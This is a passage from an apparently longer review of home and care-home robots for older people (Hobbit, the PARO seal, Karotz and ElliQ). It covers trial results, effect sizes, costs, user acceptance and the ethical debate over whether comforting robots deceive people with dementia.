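The robot may have been working properly. Its program sent it on patrol every three hours and had it find the user before an appointment in its calendar. A user sitting in an armchair could not have told these scheduled trips from a fault.

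*Predictability*, unlike reliability, is how well the person can tell what the robot will do next, and why. If Maria's robot starts every patrol on time but nobody has told her about patrols, it is reliable but still startles her. If it can never see dark objects on her dark carpet, it is unreliable at that task but quite predictable, and she will soon stop asking it to try.

Unpredictable behaviour also makes it harder to match trust to reliability. The model by Guo and Yang described earlier counts successes and failures, which assumes that the person can tell them apart. Several of Hobbit's users could not. In Sweden, women pressed the "rest" button to send the robot back to its dock. The designers had meant the button for when somebody went out or slept, so it also stopped patrols and reminders. The women then reported that patrols and reminders worked only now and then. Other users asked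 the robot to fetch objects that they had never taught it to recognise. When people reached for the touch screen, the robot sometimes registered the movement as a gesture telling it to come closer.

Bajones reports that users who did not understand why the robot had left its dock cancelled what it was doing, ending patrols that might have helped them. Some users blamed themselves when the robot didn't react as they expected. "I do not always understand what it is doing," said one user, who therefore couldn't rely on it.

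Much of this would be easy to fix. The robot could announce that it was leaving to check on the user, and the screen could grey out the fetch command until the robot had learned an object. An off switch would have been harder to provide. The Swedish participants wanted one, particularly for when they left home, but after a shutdown a team member had to come and recalibrate the cameras and the arm, so the participants could not turn off a robot that moved around their homes by itself.

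One person's decision shows that improving a robot's success rate will not satisfy everybody, but it can't establish that predictability matters more than reliability, and the others kept robots that ran the same program. Vincze and Bajones go further and argue that users care more about the robot always doing what they expect than about engineers' measures of robustness. In their experience, people understand that a robot will sometimes fail, as long as it reports the failure, and are generally willing to help.

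### Thresholds, doors and summer heat

The homes caused problems for the robot that a laboratory would not have revealed. Many had door thresholds as high as 25 mm. The team covered these with rubber ramps, sometimes taped to the floor, but the ramps could shake the robot's head so much that its camera needed recalibrating. Some Swedish homes had doorways 70 cm wide, which left the 56 cm wide robot 7 cm on each side. The narrowest doors were 60 cm wide, leaving 2 cm on each side.

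People had to take up carpets and move furniture, cables and sometimes mirrors. If someone moved a chair during the trial, the robot could lose track of its position and run into things until a team member reset it. Visiting grandchildren caused similar trouble, according to Lund University's *Robots are developed based on an erroneous view of elderly user*. The robot's fan was loud, its lights were too bright for a bedroom at night, and it warmed the room in summer.

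These homes were also easier for a robot, because the researchers had turned down any with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets. In Sweden, they chose the seven most suitable participants from 28 volunteers. An ordinary sample of older people's homes would have more places Hobbit could not go, including rooms where somebody might fall.

Vincze and colleagues recommend a round robot about 40 cm across with the arm inside its outline, though they admit that this is technically difficult. Even a slimmer robot would require people to change their homes to some extent. Most participants were rather glad when Hobbit left and they could put the carpets back, though they missed it for about a day.

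### Price, and why people would rather rent

The team's two accounts of affordability differ. Vincze and Bajones report that people would accept a price similar to a cheaper car's, and that a version with a head, an arm and the ability to learn objects had the best market prospects at 15,000 euros. Vincze and colleagues conclude that the target users could not yet afford the robot at 16,000 euros. People may well have thought the price fair for a robot that worked but been unable to pay it.

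Participants preferred renting to buying because they did not know how long they would need a robot. This is sensible for an 80-year-old whose health may change within a year. Renting also limits her loss if the robot does not fit through the bathroom door. Neither the rental nor the purchase price includes much of the support that kept Hobbit running, such as a 24-hour telephone contact and home visits from engineers.

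### A helper or a companion

The researchers had expected people to want a companion, and they designed the trial partly to test this. They thought people would grow attached to a robot if they helped it and it helped them in return, an idea they called *mutual care*. For the first 11 days, Hobbit behaved like a device. The researchers then switched it to a companion mode without telling the participants. It began using the person's name, starting conversations and staying in the room for up to half an hour after finishing a task. If the person had helped it, it offered to return the favour, for example by playing music.

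The switch had no effect on people's ratings of attachment or mutual support. People liked hearing their names, but nobody noticed that the robot was keeping them company more. The offers of favours annoyed people so much that the researchers cut them back during the trial.

Vincze and Bajones list safety first among the things people wanted, followed by help with tasks that had become difficult, then encouragement to stay active. People were not interested in a robot that would replace human contact, and their friends and relatives liked that idea even less.

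*Social service robots to support independent living* (Pripfl, Körtner and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Austrian participants saw Hobbit as more of a toy. Its music and games worked on most days but its arm did not, so people who wanted a helper got a robot that mainly entertained them. The failure of mutual care is therefore poor evidence against companion robots in general, because it is difficult to feel supported by a robot that can't find your glasses, however it addresses you.

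Some participants did value the robot's company, though one said, "He's interesting and amusing, but I don't want to live with him forever." One Swedish woman compared it to a butler and found its company undemanding because she decided when to have it. Another thought it could be a companion for someone less active and with fewer friends than herself. All seven Swedish women spoke of other, frailer people as the ones who needed such a robot. When older people say that robots will be useful, they may mean useful to somebody else, and a questionnaire on acceptance would probably not pick up the difference.

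### What 18 homes can show

The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether the robot changed anyone's confidence or fear of falling. Scores might have shifted over three summer weeks without the robot, or because researchers kept visiting. Everyone used the device mode first and the companion mode second. If the companion mode made people fonder of the robot just as its novelty wore off, the two effects could have cancelled out.

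With only 16 people in the analysis, a finding of no significant change is also weak evidence that nothing changed. On a simple count of whose scores rose and whose fell, at least 13 of the 16 would have had to move in the same direction for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The participants were volunteers who were curious about robots. Some felt obliged to use the robot every day, and some may have praised it to please the researchers. Their use over the three weeks therefore probably overstates how much they would have used a robot they had bought. Frennert and colleagues recommend trials of at least two months and advise fixing faults as they appear, because otherwise people report the same ones every week.

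The trial is much stronger evidence for findings that do not need a comparison group. A 25 mm threshold stops the robot no matter who lives there, and 555 alarms without an emergency are too many in any sample. The finding that people used their own grippers and televisions instead of the robot comes from only seven homes, but the researchers observed it directly.

### Home trials since then

Some findings from recent trials match Hobbit's, though the robots were very different. *Co-STAR* (2026) put a robot that leads mental exercises into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. They completed 31 sessions, and six of the nine households reached the usual target of two a week. Technical faults hindered people more often than lack of motivation did, and four participants asked to keep the robot longer.

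*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) describes five women aged 85 to 90 who lived with a talking robot for 18 months, far longer than anyone had Hobbit. All had mild cognitive impairment or a psychosis that began late in life. They found the robot easy to use, and four of the five wanted to continue. As with Hobbit, the standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Five people are too few to show how common it is to want to keep such a robot, and owners of other talking companions have often stopped using them.

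These robots had an easier job than Hobbit because neither had to pick up a glasses case. In the closest recent study of a fetching robot, *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026), researchers demonstrated the Labrador, which delivers items around the house, to 33 older people, carers and service providers, then gave them a five-to-ten-minute survey. They did not leave the robot in anyone's home, so the answers are about imagined use, like those of the 113 people surveyed before the Hobbit trial.

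*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) still lists reliability gaps and maintenance among the problems that short trials rarely expose. It advises teams to log every missed docking and lost network connection, and how long the robot takes to recover. It is still unknown whether people like Hobbit's participants would regularly use a better arm, although trials of Stretch, a slimmer robot with one arm, come closer to answering this.

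## PARO: the robot seal in dementia care

PARO is a robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. It lies on a table or in someone's lap and responds to stroking and speech. It has no task that it could fail as visibly as Hobbit did when it failed to pick up a glasses case from the floor. Care homes use PARO mostly with people who have dementia, hoping that it will calm or cheer them, and researchers have studied it more than any other robot pet.

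### What PARO does, and why it is a seal

Takanori Shibata began developing PARO in 1993 at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The robot has a soft touch sensor between its hard skeleton and its white fur (Shibata and Sabanovic, 2008). It also senses light, its own balance, the direction of sounds and some speech. Motors move its neck, flippers and each eyelid, but it cannot crawl. It makes sounds like a real seal pup's and can learn a name. Its behaviour depends on what it senses, on internal states in its program and on the time of day.

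PARO is also programmed not to act upset if a person with dementia hits it, because reacting that way could make the situation worse, according to AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*.

Shibata also built a robot cat and a robot dog. He told Gulf Times that people compared them with real animals and "expected too much". People expect a cat to purr and a dog to fetch, as Cosmos' *Pleased to meet you* notes, and the robots could not always do so. Few people have met a baby harp seal, so most cannot tell how PARO differs from a real one.

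Shibata and Sabanovic write that PARO is not meant to do physical work or provide a service, so reliability hardly applies to it. Chang and Sabanovic (2013) report that Shibata calls the design "underdetermined", meaning that the people who interact with PARO largely decide what it is for. PARO can still fail to help a resident, but one who holds it for a while and loses interest has not seen it make a mistake.

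Some nursing home staff doubt that an unfamiliar animal is best. For *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, Koh, Toomey and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 nurses, managers and other staff in Irish nursing homes. The staff found the seal culturally unfamiliar and thought a robotic cat would mean more to residents. However, only one of the 22 had used PARO, and the researchers relied on a five-minute video to introduce it.

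### The Australian trial

The largest trial of PARO took place in 28 care homes in and around Brisbane in 2014 and 2015. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, enrolled 415 residents with dementia, whose average age was about 85. They randomised whole homes instead of individuals, so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, 138 residents received PARO. In ten homes, 140 received the same seal with its robotics switched off, and in the other nine, 137 continued usual care.

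On Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, left, and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier studies someone had led the sessions, which made it hard to separate the seal's effect from that person's.

The researchers filmed residents for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it, at several points in the trial. Coders then measured how long each resident looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure or agitation. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about residents' agitation. These are the main results, with effect sizes where the difference was statistically significant:

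| Outcome | PARO against switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with PARO (0.61) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Talking | More with PARO (0.29) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More with PARO (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Neutral mood | No significant difference | Less with PARO (0.18) | Less with the seal (0.20) |
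| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less with PARO (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Agitation in staff ratings | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 means that an average resident with PARO did better than about 55% of residents with usual care. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. An effect of 0.61 means that an average resident with PARO looked at it more than about 73% of residents given the switched-off seal looked at theirs.

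The staff ratings are weak evidence either way. Many staff left the questionnaire partly or entirely blank, and the researchers replaced missing answers with earlier ones, which could have hidden a real change. Each video coder worked on only one group, so a difference between coders could look like a difference between groups, although checks found that the coders agreed very closely.

The averages also hide a change over time. The next table gives the rise in each score from the 15 minutes before a session to the 15 minutes during it (for usual care, from one quarter of an hour to the next):

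| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal: PARO | 27.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Looking at the seal: switched off | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Pleasure: PARO | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Pleasure: switched off | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Pleasure: usual care | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first week, PARO gave residents much more pleasure than the switched-off seal. By week 5 the difference was no longer significant, and by week 10 residents' pleasure with PARO had fallen by more than half. Residents still looked at PARO more than twice as much as at the other seal. Five weeks after the last session, Moyle and colleagues found no lasting benefit from either seal.

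Anger rose slightly in the PARO group in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, a few residents were angry because the session had interrupted them, because other residents kept handling the seal, or because the research assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues treat the anger as a possible side effect.

### How much the robotics add

Residents in both seal groups had a visitor three times a week who handed them a soft, heavy seal. Residents in usual care had no such visits, so any advantage over usual care could come partly from the visit. Comparing the two seal groups is the better test of the robotics, because the seals differed only in that one moved, made sounds and responded.

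In the first table, only PARO differed significantly from usual care, but the direct comparison between the seals found no significant difference in agitation. The table therefore doesn't show that only PARO calms people. The video score for agitation improved by 3.33 points more with PARO than with usual care, and by 2.05 points more with the switched-off seal. Taken at face value, the switched-off seal provided 62% of PARO's calming effect without any robotics. For pleasure, the gains were 1.12 and 0.32, so the switched-off seal provided only 29% of PARO's effect.

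Both percentages are very imprecise. For agitation, the trial's margin of error runs from a 1.66-point advantage for the switched-off seal to a 4.21-point advantage for PARO, so the robotics might add nothing or might account for the entire benefit. The trial does establish that the robotics make people look at the seal and talk more. That has some value in homes where the recordings showed residents mostly sitting, lying down, sleeping or walking about aimlessly.

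Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be a suitable alternative when money is short. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they tested a switched-off PARO, which has the weight, fur and face of a robot that costs about US$6,000. An ordinary soft toy might work just as well, but they did not test one.

The trial's cost analysis, *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation* (2018), found almost no difference in value for money between PARO and the same seal switched off. PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal cost $37.26 more. Each point of reduced agitation on the staff questionnaire cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the switched-off seal. These figures imply improvements of 3.9 and 2.9 points, which match the raw differences between the groups' average scores. But those differences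 were not statistically significant, so the true cost per point could be far higher, and it would be meaningless if neither seal reduced agitation. The analysis concludes that both seals are good value because they cost much less per point than estimates for group activities and sensory therapies.

Other studies are somewhat more favourable to PARO. In *Interaction Matters*, an experiment that did not concern dementia, touching PARO reduced pain and stress more when the robot was on than when it was off. Participants each had one session of about 45 minutes, so novelty may have helped, as it seems to have done in the first week in Brisbane. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents*, pooled randomised trials and found less agitation with PARO than in control groups (effect size 0.32). In the interview studies they reviewed, residents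 and staff also described less loneliness and depression and a better quality of life, but the pooled trials showed no significant effect on any of these.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more time with PARO helps. The robot sat on a table in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for an hour at a time, either once or three times a week, for a month. Among the 85 residents analysed, symptoms did not improve significantly more with three weekly sessions than with one (p = 0.068), but the carers of residents who had three sessions reported a significantly larger fall in the burden of looking after them.

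The fall in burden could be real, but it could also reflect what carers expected, because they knew how often residents had PARO sessions. The residents in the three-session group also had milder symptoms to begin with, and the trial had no group without PARO. It ended early because of COVID-19, and PARO's inventor was one of its authors.

### Who turns it away

Residents' reactions to PARO at one Australian care home ranged from excitement to instant refusal. Birks, Bodak and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, interviewed the three recreational therapists who had used two of the seals there for about four months. One therapist estimated that more than half the residents were interested, while other residents thought it was "a load of rubbish".

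The residents who dismissed PARO immediately tended to be the more mentally able, and some residents with dementia seemed not to realise that it wasn't a real animal. This could mean that people accept PARO only when they misunderstand it. Or more able people could simply have better ways to spend their time, like the neighbour in the earlier example who could fetch her own tablets. The first explanation does not fit one resident who has no cognitive problems but can barely move. Her eyes "sparkle" when a therapist puts the seal on her bed table.

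Researchers don't know how often people refuse PARO. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2019) reviewed 29 papers in *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, and only one gave a refusal rate, which was one person in ten. Other papers describe people who seemed embarrassed to be seen with the robot, or who became frightened, angry or agitated. A resident who enjoys PARO one day may not want it the next.

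Some staff in Birks's study called PARO "that toy" and worried that it treated residents like children. Others called it a waste of money. A few suspected it was recording them and would not talk near it until someone confirmed it was off. PARO contains a microphone, but it processes sound internally and does not store conversations. Staff could not have known this by looking at it, and their doubts seem to have been more about their employer than about the seal.

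The therapists believed that the doubters had not seen what PARO could do, and invited them to watch. Staff then saw a man they knew as bad-tempered smiling and singing. Another man, who had been shouting for help, stopped when he saw the seal and was still quiet 20 minutes after it had gone. But the therapists felt responsible for making PARO a success, and Birks and colleagues did not interview any residents, so the study lacks first-hand accounts from those who refused it.

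Hygiene is a more practical objection. Staff cannot regularly remove PARO's fur or machine-wash it, and they have to clean the robot between users. In a British hospital, PARO stayed within the cleanliness limits for nine months, but staff found the cleaning long and tiresome. One of the Irish nursing homes threw away a robotic cat during the pandemic.

Nearly all the Irish participants also thought their homes could not afford PARO. Hung and colleagues describe its use as low overall, yet AIST says that 80% of Danish local governments have introduced it. Denmark first evaluated PARO in a national project, and it trains staff to use the robot. Singapore's government subsidises up to the full price. Some apparent rejection elsewhere may therefore be due to a lack of money.

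### Fitting it into a working day

Staff can like what PARO does for residents and still decide not to use it. In *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026), ten residents of a Canadian dementia unit had group sessions with PARO twice a week for four weeks, taking turns of five to ten minutes. Ten staff members then watched five short clips of the sessions and discussed whether they could use the robot in their everyday work.

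Seven residents regularly held, stroked or kissed PARO. The other three preferred to watch, and one said that seeing the others with it made him happy. Staff noticed residents talking to each other, which was rare on the unit. They also liked that residents who were always receiving care had something to look after.

Much of this depended on staff, who put PARO within reach, guided residents' hands to it and told them things like "He likes you". Several residents in wheelchairs struggled to hold the robot, which is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, so somebody had to steady it. Staff also worried that residents would try to feed it, as some had done with another robotic animal. Cleaning, charging and storing it would take more time. The manager had hoped for something that would occupy residents and free staff for other work. A later section describes a similar problem that James Wright found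 with robots in a Japanese care home.

The Brisbane trial suggests that staff may overestimate how much help residents need with PARO. Research assistants left residents alone with the seal, and the residents still engaged with it. But the assistants, who were supplied by the research project, delivered and collected the seal, and an ordinary care home would have to find someone to do that.

The Canadian unit also had dolls and robotic cats with a simulated heartbeat, which cost a couple of hundred dollars. The manager said residents liked these "just as much" and concluded that "a high functional robot is not really needed". Much like Hobbit's users, who kept using their hand-held grippers, people here turned down a robot that worked because they already had something cheaper that worked about as well.

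### Is the comfort a deception?

Some critics object to PARO even when it works, because they think it works by deceiving people. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged care consultant, made the case against robot companions in general in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that robots cannot feel friendship, love or concern, so a person who feels cared for by a robot must be mistaken.

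Sparrow and Sparrow consider this false belief bad in two ways. People have a duty to see the world accurately, and failing to do so is a minor moral failure, though Robert Sparrow had called the duty only a weak one in *The march of the robot dogs*. More seriously, people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give somebody a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to live in it, which suggests that they want more from life than pleasant experiences. If so, a robot that makes people happy through a false belief does not improve their lives, and whoever gives it to them is using deception to manage them.

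Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, came to a similar worry after watching PARO in use. In the London Review of Books (2006), she describes a woman in a nursing home near Boston who was sad because her son had broken off contact, and who sat with PARO while Turkle recorded her reactions. The seal could not understand her loss. The Humanist's *Paro the Robotic Seal* reports that seeing a resident with the robot for the first time left Turkle "profoundly depressed".

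One reply is that PARO can comfort people without fooling them. Adults enjoy puppets and novels without believing in them, and the resident who could barely move presumably knew the seal was a machine. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that this can happen but think it would do little lasting good, and they compare it to having an interesting view from the window.

The switched-off seal also complicates their argument, because if much of the calming effect came from holding something soft, it did not depend on a machine that seems to respond with affection. A resident with dementia might still believe that a motionless seal is alive, but the objection would then apply equally to the dolls and soft toys that care homes already use.

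A second reply is that relief from distress is good whatever causes it. People who enter Nozick's machine give up their real lives, whereas PARO takes 15 minutes of an afternoon that a resident might otherwise spend asleep or shouting for help. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, rejects happiness as the measure of welfare and appeals to objective elements of welfare, meaning things that are good for a person whether or not she enjoys them. This is a strong argument against replacing care staff with robots, but a much weaker one against lending PARO to a frightened person, unless it takes the place of something better.

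In *We Need To Talk About Deception*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on whether a robot's deception does harm, which makes the question easier to test. One possible harm is that PARO reduces human contact. Sparrow and Sparrow expect this to happen whatever designers intend, because staff are the largest cost in aged care. Moyle and colleagues recommend using PARO when staff are busy, but not as a replacement for them. In practice, it can be hard to tell when PARO is replacing human contact. In Birks's study, a daughter who could not make her usual Thursday visit asked a therapist to take the seal to her mother instead. Doing this once would be kind, but if she stopped visiting on Thursdays, her mother would lose human contact, as Sparrow and Sparrow predict.

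False beliefs can also cause distress directly. Wei Qi Koh, who led the Irish interviews, says in AusDoc's *'Are we deliberately deceiving patients?'* that some people have thought a robot pet was dead when its battery had run out. Robot pets with less realistic fur and movement would be harder to mistake for animals, but they may be more insulting. The Irish staff valued this realism partly because it made the pets seem less childish.

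PARO moves when somebody strokes it, and a resident may interpret that in her own way, but care staff can choose how they describe it. A carer who tells her that the seal likes her is making a false claim. Saying that it moves when she strokes it would be true and might please her just as much, though no study described here has compared the two.

### What calibrated trust could mean for a person with dementia

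A resident risks little by trusting PARO, because she relies on it at most for comfort, and not for her medication or for help after a fall. She can feel for herself whether it comforts her, so her trust that it will may be well calibrated even if she is wrong about what it is.

Lee and See's distinction between performance, process and purpose helps explain how a resident can misjudge PARO. She may know from experience how it performs, that it is soft and stirs when she strokes it, but misunderstand the process and believe that it moves because it is fond of her. This matters when it changes what she does. She might try to feed the seal, grieve when its battery runs out, or give up something better to stay with it. One Canadian resident refused to go to tea, which she had always enjoyed, because she wanted to stay with PARO. Undertrust has milder consequences, because a resident who refuses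 the seal misses a possible comfort and can usually do something else.

The models of trust described earlier assume that people remember how a robot has behaved. Dementia weakens that memory, although perhaps not completely. Residents' pleasure fell over the ten weeks in Brisbane, whereas it should have stayed level if PARO had seemed new to them each time. Still, a carer cannot expect to correct a resident's false belief permanently by explaining that PARO is a robot. The resident may forget the explanation by the next session, or find it upsetting.

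Other people therefore have to do much of the calibrating. They need to notice when the seal causes distress, keep it charged or out of sight, and make sure nobody mistakes a quiet resident for one who needs no company. Residents cannot easily do this themselves. PARO's off switch is hidden between its tail fins, and Hung and colleagues report that people with dementia did not know how to use it.

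Other people also have to judge whether a resident accepts the robot. In the Brisbane trial, relatives gave written consent for residents who could not, and research assistants asked each resident for verbal agreement at every session. The Canadian researchers asked again each time PARO passed to somebody new, and took it away at any sign of discomfort. This ongoing agreement, called *assent*, suits a person with dementia better than a questionnaire about intention to use, because she does not have to imagine the future or remember the last session. Brisbane residents received PARO in an average of 25.8 of the 30 planned sessions and the switched-off seal in 24.1. This suggests most were willing to have either, although the trial did not include people who had refused at the start, and illness may explain some of the missed sessions.

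Assent shows what a person wants now, which may conflict with what she wanted before. Suppose Maria tells her daughter at 82 that she would hate for anyone to give her a toy and pretend it was alive. At 88 she has dementia, and she smiles whenever she holds PARO. Her daughter could follow the earlier wish, because Maria understood the question when she expressed it, or she could put Maria's present pleasure first, because Maria is the one who would lose it. If PARO only keeps her company for fifteen minutes and nobody lies to her about it, her present pleasure seems the better guide. Her earlier wish should count for more if the care home wants to use PARO to replace the carer who sits with her.

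Relatives and staff also have their own interests. PARO may relieve a daughter's guilt or give a carer a quieter afternoon. In the Japanese trial, carers reported a lighter burden, but residents' symptoms did not improve significantly. A home that judges PARO only by carers' reports could keep using it after residents have stopped enjoying it. Staff can also wrongly withhold it because they find it embarrassing.

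Sparrow and Sparrow proposed asking older people, after giving them full information and a real choice between robots and other kinds of care, including more time with human carers. They expected that older people asked in this way would reject most of the roles proposed for robots. People with dementia can be consulted too, though it is difficult. Koh and colleagues planned to interview some who still lived at home but could not recruit any, perhaps because the interviews would have meant thinking about their own future in a nursing home. The researchers consulted an adviser with dementia instead.

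## Karotz and ElliQ: talking companions that people drop or keep

Unlike PARO, whose sounds have no fixed meaning and so never seem wrong to a resident, Karotz and ElliQ speak in words. They read out the news, remind people of tasks and make small talk, and their users soon notice when a forecast doesn't play or a remark is unwelcome. Only a third of the households interviewed about Karotz were still in the study after six months. Officials in New York, by contrast, report that older people talk to ElliQ dozens of times a day, though part of this difference comes from whom the researchers counted.

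### A talking rabbit in 70 homes

Karotz is a rabbit-shaped device, 30 cm high, with movable ears, a light in its belly and a permanent internet connection. Maartje de Graaf and her colleagues put one in each of 70 homes for up to six months. They set it up to play news, weather forecasts and radio, give reminders, and speak random phrases so that it would seem more alive. People could add other functions themselves.

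The fullest account is *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017), which is based on interviews with people from 21 households between October 2012 and May 2013. Only five were households of older singles or couples. The rest were younger singles and couples, families and student houses, so the study is better evidence of how people in general live with a talking robot than of how older people do.

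De Graaf and colleagues separate *adoption*, the decision to start using a device, from *acceptance*, a longer process that ideally ends with the device being part of everyday life. They divide acceptance into six phases and scheduled an interview for when they expected each one to start. The last column shows the most common topic in each round of interviews and its share of everything they coded in that round.

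| Phase | Interview | Households | Commonest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | What having the robot might be like (36%) |
| Encounter | Day of arrival | 21 | Possible benefits (19%) |
| Adoption | 2 weeks after | 18 | Exploring what it does (21%) |
| Adaptation | 1 month after | 17 | Exploring what it does (15%) |
| Integration | 2 months after | 13 | Getting used to it (21%) |
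| Identification | 6 months after | 7 | Getting used to it (22%) |

In the adaptation phase, people adjust the robot to their needs, and in the integration phase they use it as part of a routine. In the identification phase, the robot has become a personal object that they are attached to or that expresses something about them. People can be in two phases at once, go back to an earlier one or stop using the robot altogether.

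People who rejected the robot dropped out of the interviews, so the number of households remaining roughly tracks how many still used it. About 19% dropped out in the first month, 24% of the rest in the second, and then about 14% a month. These rates are rough because the numbers are small, but there is no sign that people stopped leaving once they knew the robot well.

De Graaf and colleagues conclude that their framework holds, because people mostly talked about the experiences that belonged to each phase. Some of that fit comes from the method, because the interviewers asked different questions in different phases and the researchers based their coding partly on the phase descriptions. The seven remaining households also hadn't fully reached the identification phase after six months, since emotional attachment made up only 8% of what the researchers coded.

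### Refusing, stopping early and stopping late

In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) collected reasons for refusing or abandoning Karotz from all 70 homes. They conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over, and useful to keep them. *A phased framework* adds that a robot should behave predictably early on and that its social behaviour matters more over time.

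The interviews suggest what this meant in practice, although many of the comments come from people who kept using the robot. Before Karotz arrived, a 22-year-old student said she didn't think it would make any difference. Someone could refuse a robot for that reason without distrusting it. In the first weeks, people complained that some functions did not work or were hard to install. Karotz did not speak Dutch, so they had to use English or German. One man found it annoying at night until he learned how to silence it.

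Later, users got bored. A student who had tried most of the programs by six months called the robot "more like a toy". People already had phones, radios and computers that did much the same, and de Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that most robots still add less than these devices. Hobbit's users had the same reason to prefer their hand-held grippers.

Most of the people who kept Karotz for six months said they valued its sociability more than its usefulness. But some households had cut its social features to a minimum after a month, and de Graaf's doctoral thesis, *Living with robots* (2015), also concludes that not everybody appreciates social behaviour in a robot. Making a companion robot chattier may please the people who would have kept it anyway and lead the others to give it up sooner.

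Trust hardly appears in any of this. The researchers sorted people's comments into 24 kinds of experience, and none was trust. They might have overlooked it, but people also had little at stake with Karotz, whose worst failure was a missed reminder to put out the rubbish.

### When the novelty wears off

The *novelty effect* is the extra attention people give a device because it is new. With Karotz it had worn off after about two months, when most households had not yet settled into lasting use. De Graaf and colleagues argue that losing novelty and forming a habit are separate processes. They cite research in which people took an average of 66 days to establish a new behaviour, ranging from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 days for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee.

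A person may therefore go through a period when the robot is no longer interesting but using it is not yet a habit. How long this lasts probably depends on how often she uses the robot. Smartphone users in an earlier study had reached steady use after four weeks. Hobbit's three-week trial ended too soon to show what its users would have done in that period.

People can pay less attention to a robot over time without rejecting it, just as they stop noticing other things they use every day. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, people talked to a robot less by the end of the trial than in the first week, but their use then seemed to level off. A student in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of robot kittens, said the robot had "kind of blended into the rest of my life again".

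Questionnaire responses from the Karotz homes were more positive than the interviews. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* reports that people's ratings of the robot fell at first and later rose, and attributes the rise to the *mere-exposure effect*, a tendency to like things more as they become familiar. But average ratings can also rise because people who disliked the robot have dropped out. Suppose 14 of 21 people always rate it 4 out of 10 and the other seven always rate it 8. The average is 5.3 while everyone takes part and 8 once the 14 have left. Comparing early and late ratings from the same people would show how much of the rise came from people liking the robot more.

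### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp beside a touch screen. It can't move around, but its head turns and lights up, and it uses a camera and microphone to decide when to start a conversation. Its Israeli maker, Intuition Robotics, began selling it in 2022. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, gives the price as $250 to start and at least $40 a month, or at least $730 for the first year.

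Many ElliQ users pay nothing because a public agency covers the cost. In May 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give away more than 800 of the robots, at a cost of $1.4 million over two years, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023). By September 2023, more than 300 of a planned 834 people had one (Fortune, 2023). In March 2026, the number was about 750 out of 900, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which cited AP News.

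The slow start may reflect the entry requirements rather than people refusing the robot. Case managers assess each candidate and turn down people with dementia, and users need stable Wi-Fi and have to speak English. The later figure doesn't measure how many people kept the robot, because WAMC reports that the company resets returned robots and sends them to new users, so one robot may have had several users.

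The best-known results come from the state and the company:

| Result | Reported by | People counted | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 interactions and 23 minutes a day | Office for the Aging | Active users | None |
| A "95% reduction in loneliness" | Office for the Aging | 107 people who had ElliQ for at least 30 days | None |
| 80% felt less lonely when ElliQ was with them | Intuition Robotics | 173 of 278 users approached, all with at least 30 days' use | None |
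| 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better | Intuition Robotics | The same 173 | None |
| 56% said ElliQ helped them connect with other people | Intuition Robotics | The same 173 | None |

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes how the surveys worked. One of its authors, Dor Skuler, co-founded Intuition Robotics.

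If people use ElliQ 37 times in 23 minutes, each interaction lasts about 37 seconds on average. WAMC reports that more than half are purely for company. But ElliQ starts many conversations itself, so the count partly depends on how often its makers program it to speak. Someone who says "not now" ten times may have added ten interactions to the count. Counting only active users also leaves out people who have stopped using the robot.

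### What the 95% could mean

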